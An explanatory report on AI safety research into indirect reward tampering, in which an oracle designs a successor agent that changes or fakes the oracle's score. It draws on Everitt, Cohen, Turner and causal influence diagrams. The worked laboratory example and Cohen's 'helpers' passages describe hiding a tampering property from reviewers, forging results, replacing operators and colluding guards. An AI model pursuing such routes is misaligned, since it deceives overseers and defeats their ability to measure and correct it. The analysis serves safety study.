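# Indirect reward tampering by an oracle through a successor agent it designs

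## What would it mean for an oracle to tamper with its reward through an agent it designs?

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. People decide what to do with its answers, so some researchers have regarded oracles as a comparatively safe way to use a very capable system.

Indirect reward tampering is one way in which that restriction could fail. Many AI systems learn from a reward, a number that people or programs assign to their behaviour, and an oracle trained like this might come to choose its answers for their effect on the number. Suppose someone then asks it to design another AI system. The oracle could describe one that, once people have built it and set it running, seizes or edits whatever produces the oracle's reward. Call the second system a successor agent: an agent that people build and run from a design the oracle supplied. In direct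 reward tampering, by contrast, a system changes the source of its reward by its own actions, and an oracle has very few of those. (Why an advanced system would interfere with its reward at all is a separate argument, which Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, made in general form.)

### The reward process and how it goes wrong

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system chooses actions to maximise its total reward over a period called an episode. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides the work of getting a task done this way into building an agent that is good at maximising reward and building a reward process that supplies suitable rewards.

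The reward process is everything that turns events into reward. Its central part is the reward function, a rule (usually a program) that converts information about the world into a number. The process also includes a mechanism for collecting that information and often a way for people to update the rule. When humans score an oracle's answers, the scorers and the record of their scores are also part of the reward process.

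The observed reward, which the system receives, can differ from the intended reward, which it would receive if the reward process worked as its designers meant. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, slightly simplified, $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ represents the reward function actually in force, and $\Theta_*$ represents the one the designers had in mind. The observed reward is then $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ and the intended reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$. A system that maximises reward maximises the observed reward, so it does the intended task only to the extent that the two agree.

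A salesperson on commission has several dishonest ways to raise her pay without selling more. She can open the payroll file and type a larger figure into her own row, which corresponds to wireheading in the narrow sense of setting the reward signal itself to a high value. She can mislead the sales director into adopting a commission formula that favours her accounts. This is reward-function tampering, which means improperly influencing the rule that computes reward, including the feedback that trains it. Or she can leave the formula alone and file invoices for sales that never took place. This is input tampering, because the reward function receives false information about the world.

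In the technical literature, Everitt and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner placed electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats pressed a button that delivered the current and forgot to eat and sleep. As an example of reward-function tampering, they imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer, works out how to write one itself, and uses it to replace its reward function with a version that always returns the maximum. Their example of input tampering is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and so stops driving.

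"Improperly" needs a definition, because a reward function that people update from feedback will always depend somewhat on what the system does. Everitt and colleagues define it using conditions that the designers assume, explicitly or implicitly, when they expect the reward function in force to match the intended one. Typical conditions are that the agent leaves the source code alone and does not corrupt the feedback. An agent tampers with the reward function when its influence makes one of these conditions fail. The standard for inputs is looser, requiring that the relationship between the relevant facts and the reward function's inputs stay within an intended range. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows but stays within that range, while a robot that tapes a picture of a diamond over the lens does not.

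Authors disagree about which kinds of reward tampering count as "wireheading". *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, limits the word to rewriting the reward function's source code and lists feedback tampering and input tampering separately. Everitt and colleagues also include interference with the program's output, and treat wireheading as one kind of reward-function tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the word for any manipulation of the measurement process, whether in how rewards are computed or in how they are observed. Cohen and colleagues use it more broadly, for any intervention by an agent in the provision of its own reward. An agent that forges laboratory results to raise a score is therefore wireheading by Cohen and colleagues' definition but not by the survey's. The narrow sense, setting the signal itself, is more useful for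 comparing routes to tampering because it leaves "reward tampering" as the general term.

### The laboratory and its research agent

The following case is an invented illustration, and applying published definitions to it is an extension that Everitt and colleagues did not make.

A materials laboratory asks an oracle to design an AI agent that will search for better battery electrolytes. Staff review the design, build the agent, and give it computing time, a robotic bench and a login on the laboratory's network. Six months later a panel reads the agent's results and scores the oracle's design from 0 to 10. The score goes into a database, and a program converts it into the oracle's reward.

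The laboratory waits half a year because scoring an answer on first reading has a known weakness. Michael Cohen's post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) describes an AI system that a human operator questions from inside a sealed room. In the discussion under the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that such a system yields answers that look good to a human rather than answers that are good. Waiting for results deals with much of that problem, but it also makes the score depend on everything the research agent does in the meantime, including any tampering with the score.

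Suppose the oracle selects its answer only by predicted reward. The best honest design it could describe would earn a 7. Another design would produce an agent that does passable research, which the panel would rate 5 without interference, but that also ensures the database records a 10. The oracle submits this second design. A line of code reading "raise the score" would be unlikely to pass review, so the tampering is more likely to come from something diffuse, such as a training objective or a selection of training data from which the behaviour later emerges. This is difficult for the oracle, because it has to predict what kind of agent a recipe will produce without being able to try the recipe itself.

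When the oracle submits its design, it has only produced a text, and nothing has happened to the reward process. For the tampering to go ahead, the reviewers must approve the design. They have to think it is worth the money, and either miss its one important property or consider that property harmless.

Engineers build the agent, and they substitute components, fix what they take to be bugs, and retrain when the first version disappoints. Any of these changes could remove the feature even if no one suspected it was there. If the feature survives, the agent still has to work well enough for the staff to keep it running for months, and it has to gain some access to the reward process, such as a database credential or the panel's trust.

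The interference comes only then, and it can take any of the forms already described. The agent may log in and change the 5 to a 10, which is wireheading on the oracle's behalf. It may persuade the panel to adopt a scoring guide that gives full marks to whatever the agent has produced. Or it may fabricate measurements, so that an honest panel using an untampered guide arrives at 10. In each case, the intended reward is 5 and the observed reward is 10.

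This can count as tampering by the oracle even though another system performed every forbidden act. Under the definition that Everitt and colleagues use, a system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it is able to cause the event and the event in turn increases its observed reward. The definition doesn't require the cause to be direct. If the oracle can bring about the edit by choosing one answer over another, and the edit raises its reward, then the edit qualifies, however many engineers and months lie in between. This depends mostly on whether the oracle is able to cause the edit, since that ability could fail at any of the steps above.

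### What it is easy to confuse with this

A design may simply be bad. The research agent could waste its budget, or break the bench, or even damage the score: imagine a badly written clean-up routine that deletes half the database and leaves every remaining entry at the default value of 10. The outcome is the same as in the tampering case. Read literally, the condition-based definition might even count it as tampering, since an assumption of the designers has failed through the influence of the oracle's answer. What is missing is any role for the outcome in the choice of the design. One could in principle check for this by moving the score to a place the agent cannot reach, letting the oracle know, and asking the question again. An oracle that is merely incompetent would give much the same design as before. One that chose the design for its effect on the database would have no reason to repeat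 it. (Running the check on a system that might recognise it as a check is another matter.)

Flattery influences the scorer through the content of the answer. An oracle that writes what the reviewers like to hear may get a bad design approved, and under immediate scoring it would also get a high reward, with no successor involved. In the *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* discussion, Cohen conceded that the task an operator can actually reward in his own system is to respond with an answer that sounds plausible. The line between flattery and direct tampering is blurred, though. Social media algorithms may influence their users' emotional state to collect more "likes", and Everitt and colleagues would call this tampering if it really happens and the intended task was to serve useful content. By the same reasoning, an answer that left a scorer unable to judge would be direct reward tampering.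 Ordinary flattery exploits known weaknesses in the scorer's judgement without disabling it.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, from reward gaming, in which it exploits a misspecified reward function. Suppose the laboratory had scored the design by the number of reports the research agent files. An oracle could game this score by proposing an agent that files ten thousand true but trivial reports, and collect its reward of 10 while every part of the reward process works as built. A better reward function, such as one that counts useful electrolytes instead of reports, would in principle solve the gaming problem, but it would not stop an agent that edits the database afterwards. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* concludes that wireheading calls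 for architectures in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot come to control them.

Forged results are hard to classify as either gaming or reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering in their introduction, but later describe input tampering as a type of gaming in which false input fools the reward function. They also provide a workable test, which is whether the relationship between the facts and the scorers' evidence still holds. A single report of an experiment that never took place breaks that relationship, while ten thousand trivial reports of real experiments leave it intact.

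### Where the idea comes from

The idea that an oracle's influence could pass into a system it designs predates the current discussion. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012) remarked in *Thinking Inside the Box* that an oracle which improves itself determines the mind of the next oracle. The research agent is a different sort of successor because it acts in the world, but its properties also follow from choices the oracle made.

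Cohen added the motive of winning a reward. The occasion was a question about AI debate, a training method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, had proposed. Two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. A commenter under Cohen's 2019 post asked whether debate was safe in the sense that Cohen was claiming for his own design. Cohen said no. Either debater, he wrote, has an incentive to get the operator to create another artificial agent, which would take over the world, replace the operator and settle the debate in that debater's favour. The operator is the judge, and therefore part of the reward process, so this is indirect reward tampering in its most drastic form. (Armstrong has since described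 a variant in which several oracles reward one another through such an agent.)

Cohen returned to the point in *The “AI Debate” Debate* (2020), where he called it his main concern about the method. He first considered a single agent, without a second debater, that can only print words on a screen, which is close to an oracle. He was fairly confident that such an agent would never construct a catastrophic argument if it cared only about the next thing the operator types. With a long enough horizon, he thought it very likely that the agent would take over the world to control what it observes. Adding the second debater did little to reassure him if both debaters are trying to push the operator in dangerous directions.

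One commenter doubted that even a short horizon would make the system safe. If the researchers unplugged the keyboard and left for a month's holiday, the commenter argued, a system concerned only with its next input would have a strong incentive to create a superintelligence to supply the right one, perhaps by writing out enough code to get it started. Cohen replied that his agent chooses a single word at a time, and the commenter granted that an agent held strictly to one word out and one word in would be "probably safe, and totally useless". They disagreed about how much an answer can contain and how long the system can wait for its effects. A laboratory that asks for the complete design of a research agent, and scores it after six months, allows both a long answer and a long wait.

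## Why might an advanced agent interfere with the way its reward is provided?

An oracle has a reason to design a successor that edits the oracle's score only if the oracle cares about the score separately from the work it should measure. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent could come to treat its score this way just by learning competently about its own situation. They analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from observations, and find that it can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal refers to. When people send a large reward because something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

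In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen split the argument into six numbered assumptions. In his view, the only uncertainty is whether those assumptions hold, and if they do, the conclusion follows in practice as well as in theory. He considers that outcome likely.

### The box and the camera

Cohen's example assumes that the problem of measuring what people care about is already solved. A magic box correctly reports how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, by displaying a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits from the image, and the result goes to a reinforcement learning agent as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions change the number, because nobody has written a program for the real world the way they have written the rules of chess into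 a chess program.

Cohen has seen no convincing proposal for giving an agent its goal by typing in a sentence such as "make the world better". The agent picks its actions by a calculation over past actions and observations, and the sentence would have to enter that calculation and have the effect its author intended. Cohen doesn't claim that this is impossible, but until someone finds a way, some physical system, such as the camera, has to carry information about the goal to the agent.

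Over time, the agent builds a record of its actions and the rewards that followed, and at least two models explain that record. In what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model, it equals the number the camera captures. The names refer to distance from the agent's computation. Other models also fit the record, such as one in which the reward equals the number sent down the wire from the character-recognition program.

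Ordinary experience cannot separate the two. Write $b_t$ for the number on the box at time $t$ and $c_t$ for the number the camera sees. As long as nothing comes between them, $b_t = c_t$ on every occasion, and both hypotheses predict every reward equally well. In Bayesian terms, the agent's relative confidence in them never moves from where it started:

$$\frac{P(\text{proximal} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{distal} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{proximal})}{P(\text{distal})}$$

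This ratio can change only when $b_t$ and $c_t$ differ, however many days pass. The agent can make them differ by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 1, the agent receives a reward of 1. The distal model predicted 0.4, so the agent discards it. No test of this kind could have favoured the distal model, because the wiring guarantees that reward follows the camera.

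The agent now has a model of reward in which improving the world doesn't matter. It does best by controlling what the camera sees, which is input tampering. Taping up the paper is not enough, since people would take it down and switch the agent off. Cohen therefore expects an agent with a long planning horizon to use all available resources to make sure nobody can ever interfere. It would take any further precaution (he mentions comets) that raised the probability of a million years of maximal reward, even if only from 99.9999% to 99.99999%.

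One of the interviewers asked whether people could train away the problem by holding up false numbers themselves and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. They would need a way to signal this, such as a button. The proximal model then becomes "reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button", which fits the data as well as before but is slightly more complicated. Cohen would like someone to investigate whether enough such complications could keep an agent from ever taking the model seriously.

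### The six assumptions

Cohen's assumptions, in his order but paraphrased, are these:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. It can't do very well unless it uses the early rounds to work out what earns points. An agent with only fixed habits would have no models of reward to compare.
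2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. This is what makes an unresolved question worth resolving. Cohen doesn't think it has to be true, and has designed an agent for which it fails, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents for which it holds.
3. The distal model is not far more plausible than the proximal one from the outset. For a chess program it is, because "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler theory than one involving a planet, a computer and a simulated game. Such a program would spend no time on the alternative.
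4. Testing costs little. This fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, since any experiment uses up a large share of the time it cares about.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would let it take control of its reward and keep it, and a sufficiently advanced agent would find it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in a contest that it is possible to win. People would resist a takeover, so the argument needs this to get from an attempt to a success.

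Assumptions 1 to 4 give the agent a motive to interfere, and assumptions 5 and 6 give it the means. The motive depends specifically on the proximal model. An interviewer asked whether fear of interruption fully explained the motive, so that even an agent with the right goal would seize control. Cohen answered that an agent convinced of the distal model would be trying to make the world good, because the box is assumed to be accurate. It might still seek power to make sure everything went well.

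Another suggestion was that the agent could simply rewrite the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen agreed that this could be part of an optimal plan, but said it would be a poor plan on its own because people would notice and turn the machine off.

The distal model can start well ahead and still lose, if the agent has enough time. In a written comment, Cohen argued that even when the intended reading seems quite a bit more plausible, an agent with a long horizon and a cheap test would probably try wireheading "just in case". The electrolyte laboratory can give a sense of the sizes, although the following sum is an illustration and Cohen did not make it. An honest design earns the oracle 7. A tampering design earns 10 if reward is whatever number the database holds, and 5 if reward somehow follows the panel's real opinion. Let $p$ be the probability that the oracle assigns to the database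 theory. With a single design to submit, tampering has the higher expected reward when

$$10p + 5(1-p) > 7, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.4.$$

Now suppose the episode contains $n$ designs and the oracle can return to honest designs if its first attempt earns only 5. It gains 3 points on every design if the database theory is right and loses 2 points once if it is wrong, so trying is worthwhile when $3pn > 2(1-p)$, or $p > 2/(3n+2)$. The threshold is about 6% for ten designs and under 1% for a hundred. The chance that the tampering fails, or that staff catch it, would raise these thresholds. Still, the incentive to tamper comes mostly from the length of the episode. At six months per design, ten designs handled one after another would take five years.

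### Helpers that intervene for the agent

Cohen and his co-authors also considered an agent that can only print text on a screen for a human operator. In a passage quoted in IFLScience's *Google DeepMind Scientist's Paper Finds AI Existential Catastrophe Not Just Possible*, they point out that the agent could trick the operator into giving it more direct means of affecting the world. With as little as an internet connection, they continue, an agent could follow a policy that sets up countless helpers that nobody notices or monitors. Slashdot's *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity* includes what the paper offers as a crude example, in which one helper buys, steals or builds a robot and programs it to replace the operator and "provide high reward to the original agent".

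This scenario is the closest the published argument comes to indirect reward tampering, because a second agent interferes with how the reward is provided and the first agent receives it. IFLScience describes the helper as a human whom the agent has persuaded, but in the quoted wording the agent creates its helpers over a network, which sounds more like software.

The helper and the laboratory's research agent differ mainly in how they come to exist. Nobody asked for the helper or knows it is running, whereas the staff asked for the research agent, read its design, paid for it and gave it a login. An oracle therefore needs to hide only one property of its successor, not the successor itself, and the successor starts with access that a stray program on the internet would have to steal. The disadvantage for the oracle is that many people look at the design before it runs.

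In the interview, Cohen responded to the idea of using moderately superhuman systems to guard a much more capable one. He argued that the capable agent could offer to run code that creates a helper, which would then take over and secure maximal reward for all of them. The guards would interfere with their own rewards if they could, so they would have no reason to refuse, and they would only need to keep quiet. A system that can't secure its own reward can therefore still benefit when another agent does it. This may also apply to an oracle that has the intelligence Cohen's guards lack but has no way to act.

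### When the only action is text

This report extends the published argument by applying the six assumptions, one at a time, to an oracle that designs a successor. The judgements in that extension are Cohen's only where he is named.

Limiting an oracle to text barely affects the assumptions about forming hypotheses and planning rationally, because both happen before a system acts. An oracle that receives its score six months after answering needs a fairly detailed picture of how that score is determined, so it has more reason than most systems to form hypotheses about the process.

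Whether an oracle initially finds the distal model much more plausible than the proximal one depends on what people ask it to do. An oracle that proves theorems for an automatic proof-checker is in much the same position as the chess program. Designing a research agent, by contrast, requires a working knowledge of networks, databases, robotic benches and the habits of review panels. Cohen remarks in Hear This Idea that once an agent has to model cameras and computers for its task, it needs little more to represent the theory that reward is what the camera sees. By the same reasoning, a request to design a successor is among those most likely to make the proximal model plausible to an oracle.

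Testing is much harder for an oracle, which can't hold a piece of paper in front of a camera and can only give answers. It could submit a persuasive falsehood, whose likely score is higher than its real quality, and under quick scoring this test would sacrifice little reward. A high score would show that reward follows the scorers' opinion rather than the truth, but not whether it follows their opinion or the number in the database. Telling those two apart requires someone to change the number. A clerk might do so by accident, typing 1 for 7, and an oracle that later learned of the mistake could tell which one reward follows without running a test. Otherwise the oracle has to get a tampering agent built, so it can't run the test without intervening in its reward. The assumption that tests sacrifice little reward therefore fails for the most important comparison, unless the record already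 contains an accident. An oracle with only one design to submit would need to find the database theory fairly plausible before it tried tampering, at 40% or more with the invented scores.

The assumption that changes most is that a successful intervention is available. Cohen thinks this assumption would probably not hold for his sealed-room system, in which the agent cares only about reward it receives before the door opens. His interviewer objected that an oracle rewarded for truthfulness might manipulate the person it talks to. Cohen agreed that it might, but called this bad rather than disastrous, because the harm would be limited to one operator's mind and the agent would have no interest in what the operator did after leaving.

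The laboratory gives up both protections, because people carry the design out of the room and build it, and the score arrives half a year later. Whether the oracle can intervene now depends on whether some text would lead these reviewers and engineers to build and keep running an agent that tampers. Cohen and colleagues consider it clear that many policies for tricking humans exist. That seems right, but the oracle also has to find a text that works on several people who have time to check it.

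In one respect the oracle's task is easier than that of Cohen's agent, because it can succeed with a much smaller intervention than taking over the world. Cohen doubted that his argument would apply to moderately advanced agents, because anything short of a takeover would look bad and people would shut the agent off, which is a poor outcome for an agent that maximises reward indefinitely. An oracle whose episode ends when the program reads the score needs the false 10 to remain in place only until then. If the staff discover the edit a week later, any loss comes after the period over which the oracle maximises reward.

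That leaves the contest with people. Cohen's agent can respond to each countermeasure as it comes, while an oracle submits one written design and then waits. The reviewers can take as long as they like and consult other systems. After that, they face the research agent, and the oracle's superior ability matters only to the extent that it could build that ability into the design. I don't expect a brilliant oracle to be sure of winning under these conditions, and the sixth assumption is only that it probably wins when winning is possible.

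### The objection that reward is not what a trained system wants

All of this assumes an agent that tries to maximise reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce one. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward, and he expects that trained systems mostly won't have this preference.

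On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash and cans at those moments, so the reward strengthens its tendency to deal with trash. Later the robot learns that the button exists and could seize it. Turner sees no clear reason why it would, since its training never strengthened any pursuit of button presses. If the robot cares about clearing up trash, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because it can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about buttons instead and stop clearing up the trash.

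Turner disputes the argument that training should eventually select systems that pursue reward because it selects for high reward. He answers that training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours reaching red objects exactly as much as it favours getting reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who pursue it.

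He limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly towards actions that earned reward, without learning a model of the world to plan with. He grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, would seize its reward, and he suspects the important factor is how much of a system's computation is search while it runs. Cohen's agent plans with a model of the world, so the two are to some extent describing different kinds of system.

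In Hear This Idea, Cohen first replies without using the word "reward". An agent that meets one new video game after another must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. The agent can interfere with the physical source of that observation, whatever one calls its motive. Cohen also finds it hard to believe that a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. He would describe a chess program that "just wants to win" as one that believes reward comes from winning. He prefers this wording because it draws attention to the enormous built-in bias that such a belief requires.

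Cohen points out that evolution is slow and acts only on lives that people actually lead, so it has had no time to adapt human behaviour to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a learned model of the world can generate imaginary situations in which a proxy and the reward diverge, and correct the system before it encounters one.

This dispute is partly about vocabulary, but whether the system keeps learning what its goal is while it acts is a factual question. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay that takes up Turner's claim, separates agents whose training has a cut-off from continual learners, which learn as they act. Cohen's game-playing agent keeps learning. He expects agents that can't see reward after deployment to be of limited use in some settings, but such agents exist, and his argument applies less strongly to them. The laboratory's oracle is somewhere in between. Its score does become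 reward, but only long after it has answered, so whether it plans for the score depends on how earlier training shaped it. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, asks for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms produce reward optimizers, and reports that the writer gwern had argued to Turner that a broad range of them do.

In a later essay that considered the language models of 2025, Turner kept his main claim but withdrew one of the arguments for it. He had argued that early in training, a system has no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. Language models, however, are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason and partly because models may learn the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward from their training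 text.

He still predicts that standard training will not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. In his view, "reward hacking" is almost always specification gaming, such as writing the expected answers to a set of software tests into the program, and he says that one Anthropic experiment on reward tampering supports this view. He says a published result would prove him wrong if it showed a system choosing reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and trying to influence the reward signal itself, without instructions or demonstrations that taught it to. A model's written reasoning would not settle the question, because a model that writes "to get higher reward" could be speaking loosely, repeating a pattern from its training text, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

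Even an agent that doesn't care about reward might interfere with how it is provided. In a note to Turner's 2022 essay, his collaborator Quintin Pope says that a robot would probably want control of its reward button to stop people from using it to change the robot's values. An oracle could design a successor to protect its own values in the same way, even if this didn't increase its reward.

Neither Cohen's argument nor Turner's establishes what a particular training method will produce. The case for indirect reward tampering therefore assumes that the oracle values its reward and chooses its answers accordingly.

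## What do causal diagrams say about tampering through a successor?

If an oracle chooses its answers to earn reward, it gains from a successor only if the successor's behaviour can affect that reward. That depends on how people have set up the system. One way to check is to draw a causal influence diagram, a graph of decisions, chance events and utilities whose arrows show what can affect what. Analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead used them to represent the decision problem that a machine learning system faces and to predict what the system would try to influence.

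*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering among the safety problems that researchers have modelled with causal diagrams, and describes it as an AI system's ability to "directly modify its reward function". The diagram of an oracle and its successor, further down, is an extension that does not appear in their work.

### How to read a diagram

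*Agent Incentives* gives the example of a program that chooses which posts to show a user and earns utility from clicks. The choice of posts is a decision node, drawn as a square. The clicks are a utility node, drawn as a diamond, and the program tries to maximize the expected total of its utility nodes. The other nodes are chance nodes, drawn as circles: the user's original opinions, the program's estimate of them, and the user's opinions after reading the posts.

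A solid arrow into a circle or diamond represents causal influence. Posts influence clicks both directly and through the user's later opinions. An arrow into a square, usually dotted, is an information link, which means the program has access to the value of the node where the arrow starts when it makes its decision. The program has a link from its estimate of the user's opinions but none from the opinions themselves, so it has to choose based on the estimate.

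The arrows show only which variables may depend on which. A complete model also needs a probability distribution for each circle and diamond, given the nodes that point to it. A square has no distribution until the agent picks a policy, which is a rule for making the decision based on the available information.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if influencing $X$ through its decision would make a difference to its utility. Formally, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and some alternative decision $d$,

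$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U(X_d)\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U\,].$$

Here $U$ is the agent's total utility, and both expectations are conditional on what the agent knows when it decides. $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have had if the agent had decided $d$, and $U(X_d)$ is the utility that results if $X$ takes that value while the agent's actual decision stays the same. In the example, the program has an incentive to control the user's opinions if her expected clicks on the posts it actually chose would be different had she held the opinions that angrier posts would have given her.

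Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision $D$ allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path (a route that follows the arrows) leads from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. Only the clicks and the user's later opinions meet this condition. Her original opinions also affect the clicks, and the program would gain from controlling them if it could, but no arrows lead from the posts to those opinions.

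Half of the proof needs only two cases. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, $X$ has the same value whatever the agent decides. If no path leads from $X$ to the utility, $X$ doesn't matter to the agent. The two sides of the formula are equal in both cases. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) includes a diagram of the second case, in which a variable has no influence on reward, so there is no control incentive on it. An agent may still damage such a variable as a side effect, which the definition doesn't cover.

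### A reward function the agent can reach

Everitt and colleagues applied the path test to reward tampering. They started from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the state $S_t$ and the action $A_t$ determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state yields a reward. Normally the reward function is fixed. They added a circle at each step for $\Theta_t$, the reward function in force, which changes according to a distribution

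$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t),$$

where $\Theta_*$ is the intended reward function. This distribution covers the updates that people make as well as any interference by the agent.

The agent's first action can now affect the next reward by two routes. The path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ passes through the state of the world, which is what the user cares about. The path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ passes through the reward function. Because this path exists, the paper's Claim 1 is that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. (An agent whose reward function already gives the maximum in every state has nothing to gain.)

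The paper illustrates the claim with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. The intended task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. At each step, the agent receives

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Each of the two parameters is either $-1$ or $+1$ and has its own tile on the grid. The agent flips a parameter by stepping on its tile. Another tile represents the user, and stepping on it sets the parameters to their intended values, $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. The parameters start out wrong, so the agent earns reward for rocks instead of diamonds. The designers assume that the agent will not walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles.

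An optimal standard agent sets both parameters to $+1$ and then collects rocks as well as diamonds. With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, it would receive a reward of 3 at each step once all three were in the goal area. The intended reward for that arrangement is $1 - 2 = -1$, while an agent that visited the user and did the task properly would earn 1.

The parameter tiles matter only because someone has decided that they represent the reward function. Everitt and colleagues point out that without that interpretation, we cannot say whether an agent in a standard Markov decision process has tampered. Similarly, a database row in the electrolyte laboratory is part of the reward process only because a program turns it into the oracle's reward.

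The diagram for input tampering is similar, but the reward function takes an observation $O_t$ as input instead of the state, and a new variable $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the observation relates to the relevant facts. The path $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ leads to Claim 6, that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function.

In this version of the grid, the agent and the reward function receive an observation of only four tiles near the agent. The agent can add a fake diamond to this observation by visiting a special tile. It gets the most reward by covering all four observed tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

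An agent that shares its observations with the reward function has some reason not to tamper with them, because it may need accurate observations for its later actions. Everitt and colleagues note that this reason disappears when the agent and the reward function use separate observations. An oracle that answers a single question is an extreme case, because it takes no later action that depends on the panel's evidence being accurate.

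### Drawing the oracle

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew causal diagrams of systems that only answer questions. In the simplest, the reward depends on the answer and on a state of the world that the answer does not affect, as it does when a program checks a proof. Another diagram adds an arrow from the answer to the state. Their example is a system that predicts that a company's stock will be worthless within a week. People trust the prediction, the company goes bankrupt, and the system earns full reward for its accuracy. The added arrow represents the prediction's effect on the company through the people who acted on it.

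The laboratory's diagram needs more detail between the answer and the reward. The question has an information link to the answer, $A$, which is the oracle's only decision. The answer affects what the staff decide to build, $B$, which affects what the research agent does over the next six months, $C$. The agent's behaviour partly determines which electrolytes it really finds, $S$. It may also affect the scoring arrangements, $\Theta$, which include the panel's guide and the database entry, and how faithfully the reports reflect the experiments, $\Theta^O$. The panel reads the evidence, $O$, and the reward, $R$, depends on both the evidence and the scoring arrangements.

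| Route to reward | System that acts for itself | Oracle with a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ | $A \to B \to C \to S \to O \to R$ |
| Reward-function tampering | $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ | $A \to B \to C \to \Theta \to R$ |
| Input tampering | $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ | $A \to B \to C \to \Theta^O \to O \to R$ |

This diagram shows the staff's decision as a circle, even though the staff are decision-makers, because the oracle's choice depends on how likely they are to build each thing, given its answer. Everitt and colleagues similarly included the user's updates in the distribution for $\Theta_{t+1}$.

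The oracle makes one decision, so the path test applies without adjustment. Both $\Theta$ and $\Theta^O$ lie on directed paths from the answer to the reward, so the diagram allows an incentive to control each. All of the oracle's routes, including the honest one, pass through the staff's decision and the agent's behaviour. Cutting the path before $C$ would therefore block tampering but also remove any reward for good electrolytes. To block tampering and keep that reward, the laboratory would have to cut the arrows from $C$ to the scoring process.

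One can also remove the middle of the chain. To find the overall effect of the answer on the scoring arrangements, add up the probabilities over everything the staff might build and everything the agent might then do:

$$P(\Theta \mid A) = \sum_{B,\,C} P(\Theta \mid C)\, P(C \mid B)\, P(B \mid A).$$

The sum no longer contains $B$ or $C$, and the remaining path is $A \to \Theta \to R$. Apart from the time labels, this is the path for direct tampering.

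*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* calls this operation marginalising out a variable and warns that it isn't always possible. The problem arises when the removed variable makes two others vary together. Here, an agent that spends its nights on the database finds fewer electrolytes, so $S$ and $\Theta$ are linked through $C$ even when the answer is fixed. A diagram that shows both $S$ and $\Theta$ should therefore keep $C$. Keeping $C$ doesn't change the conclusion about $\Theta$, because the directed path that the test requires can be any length.

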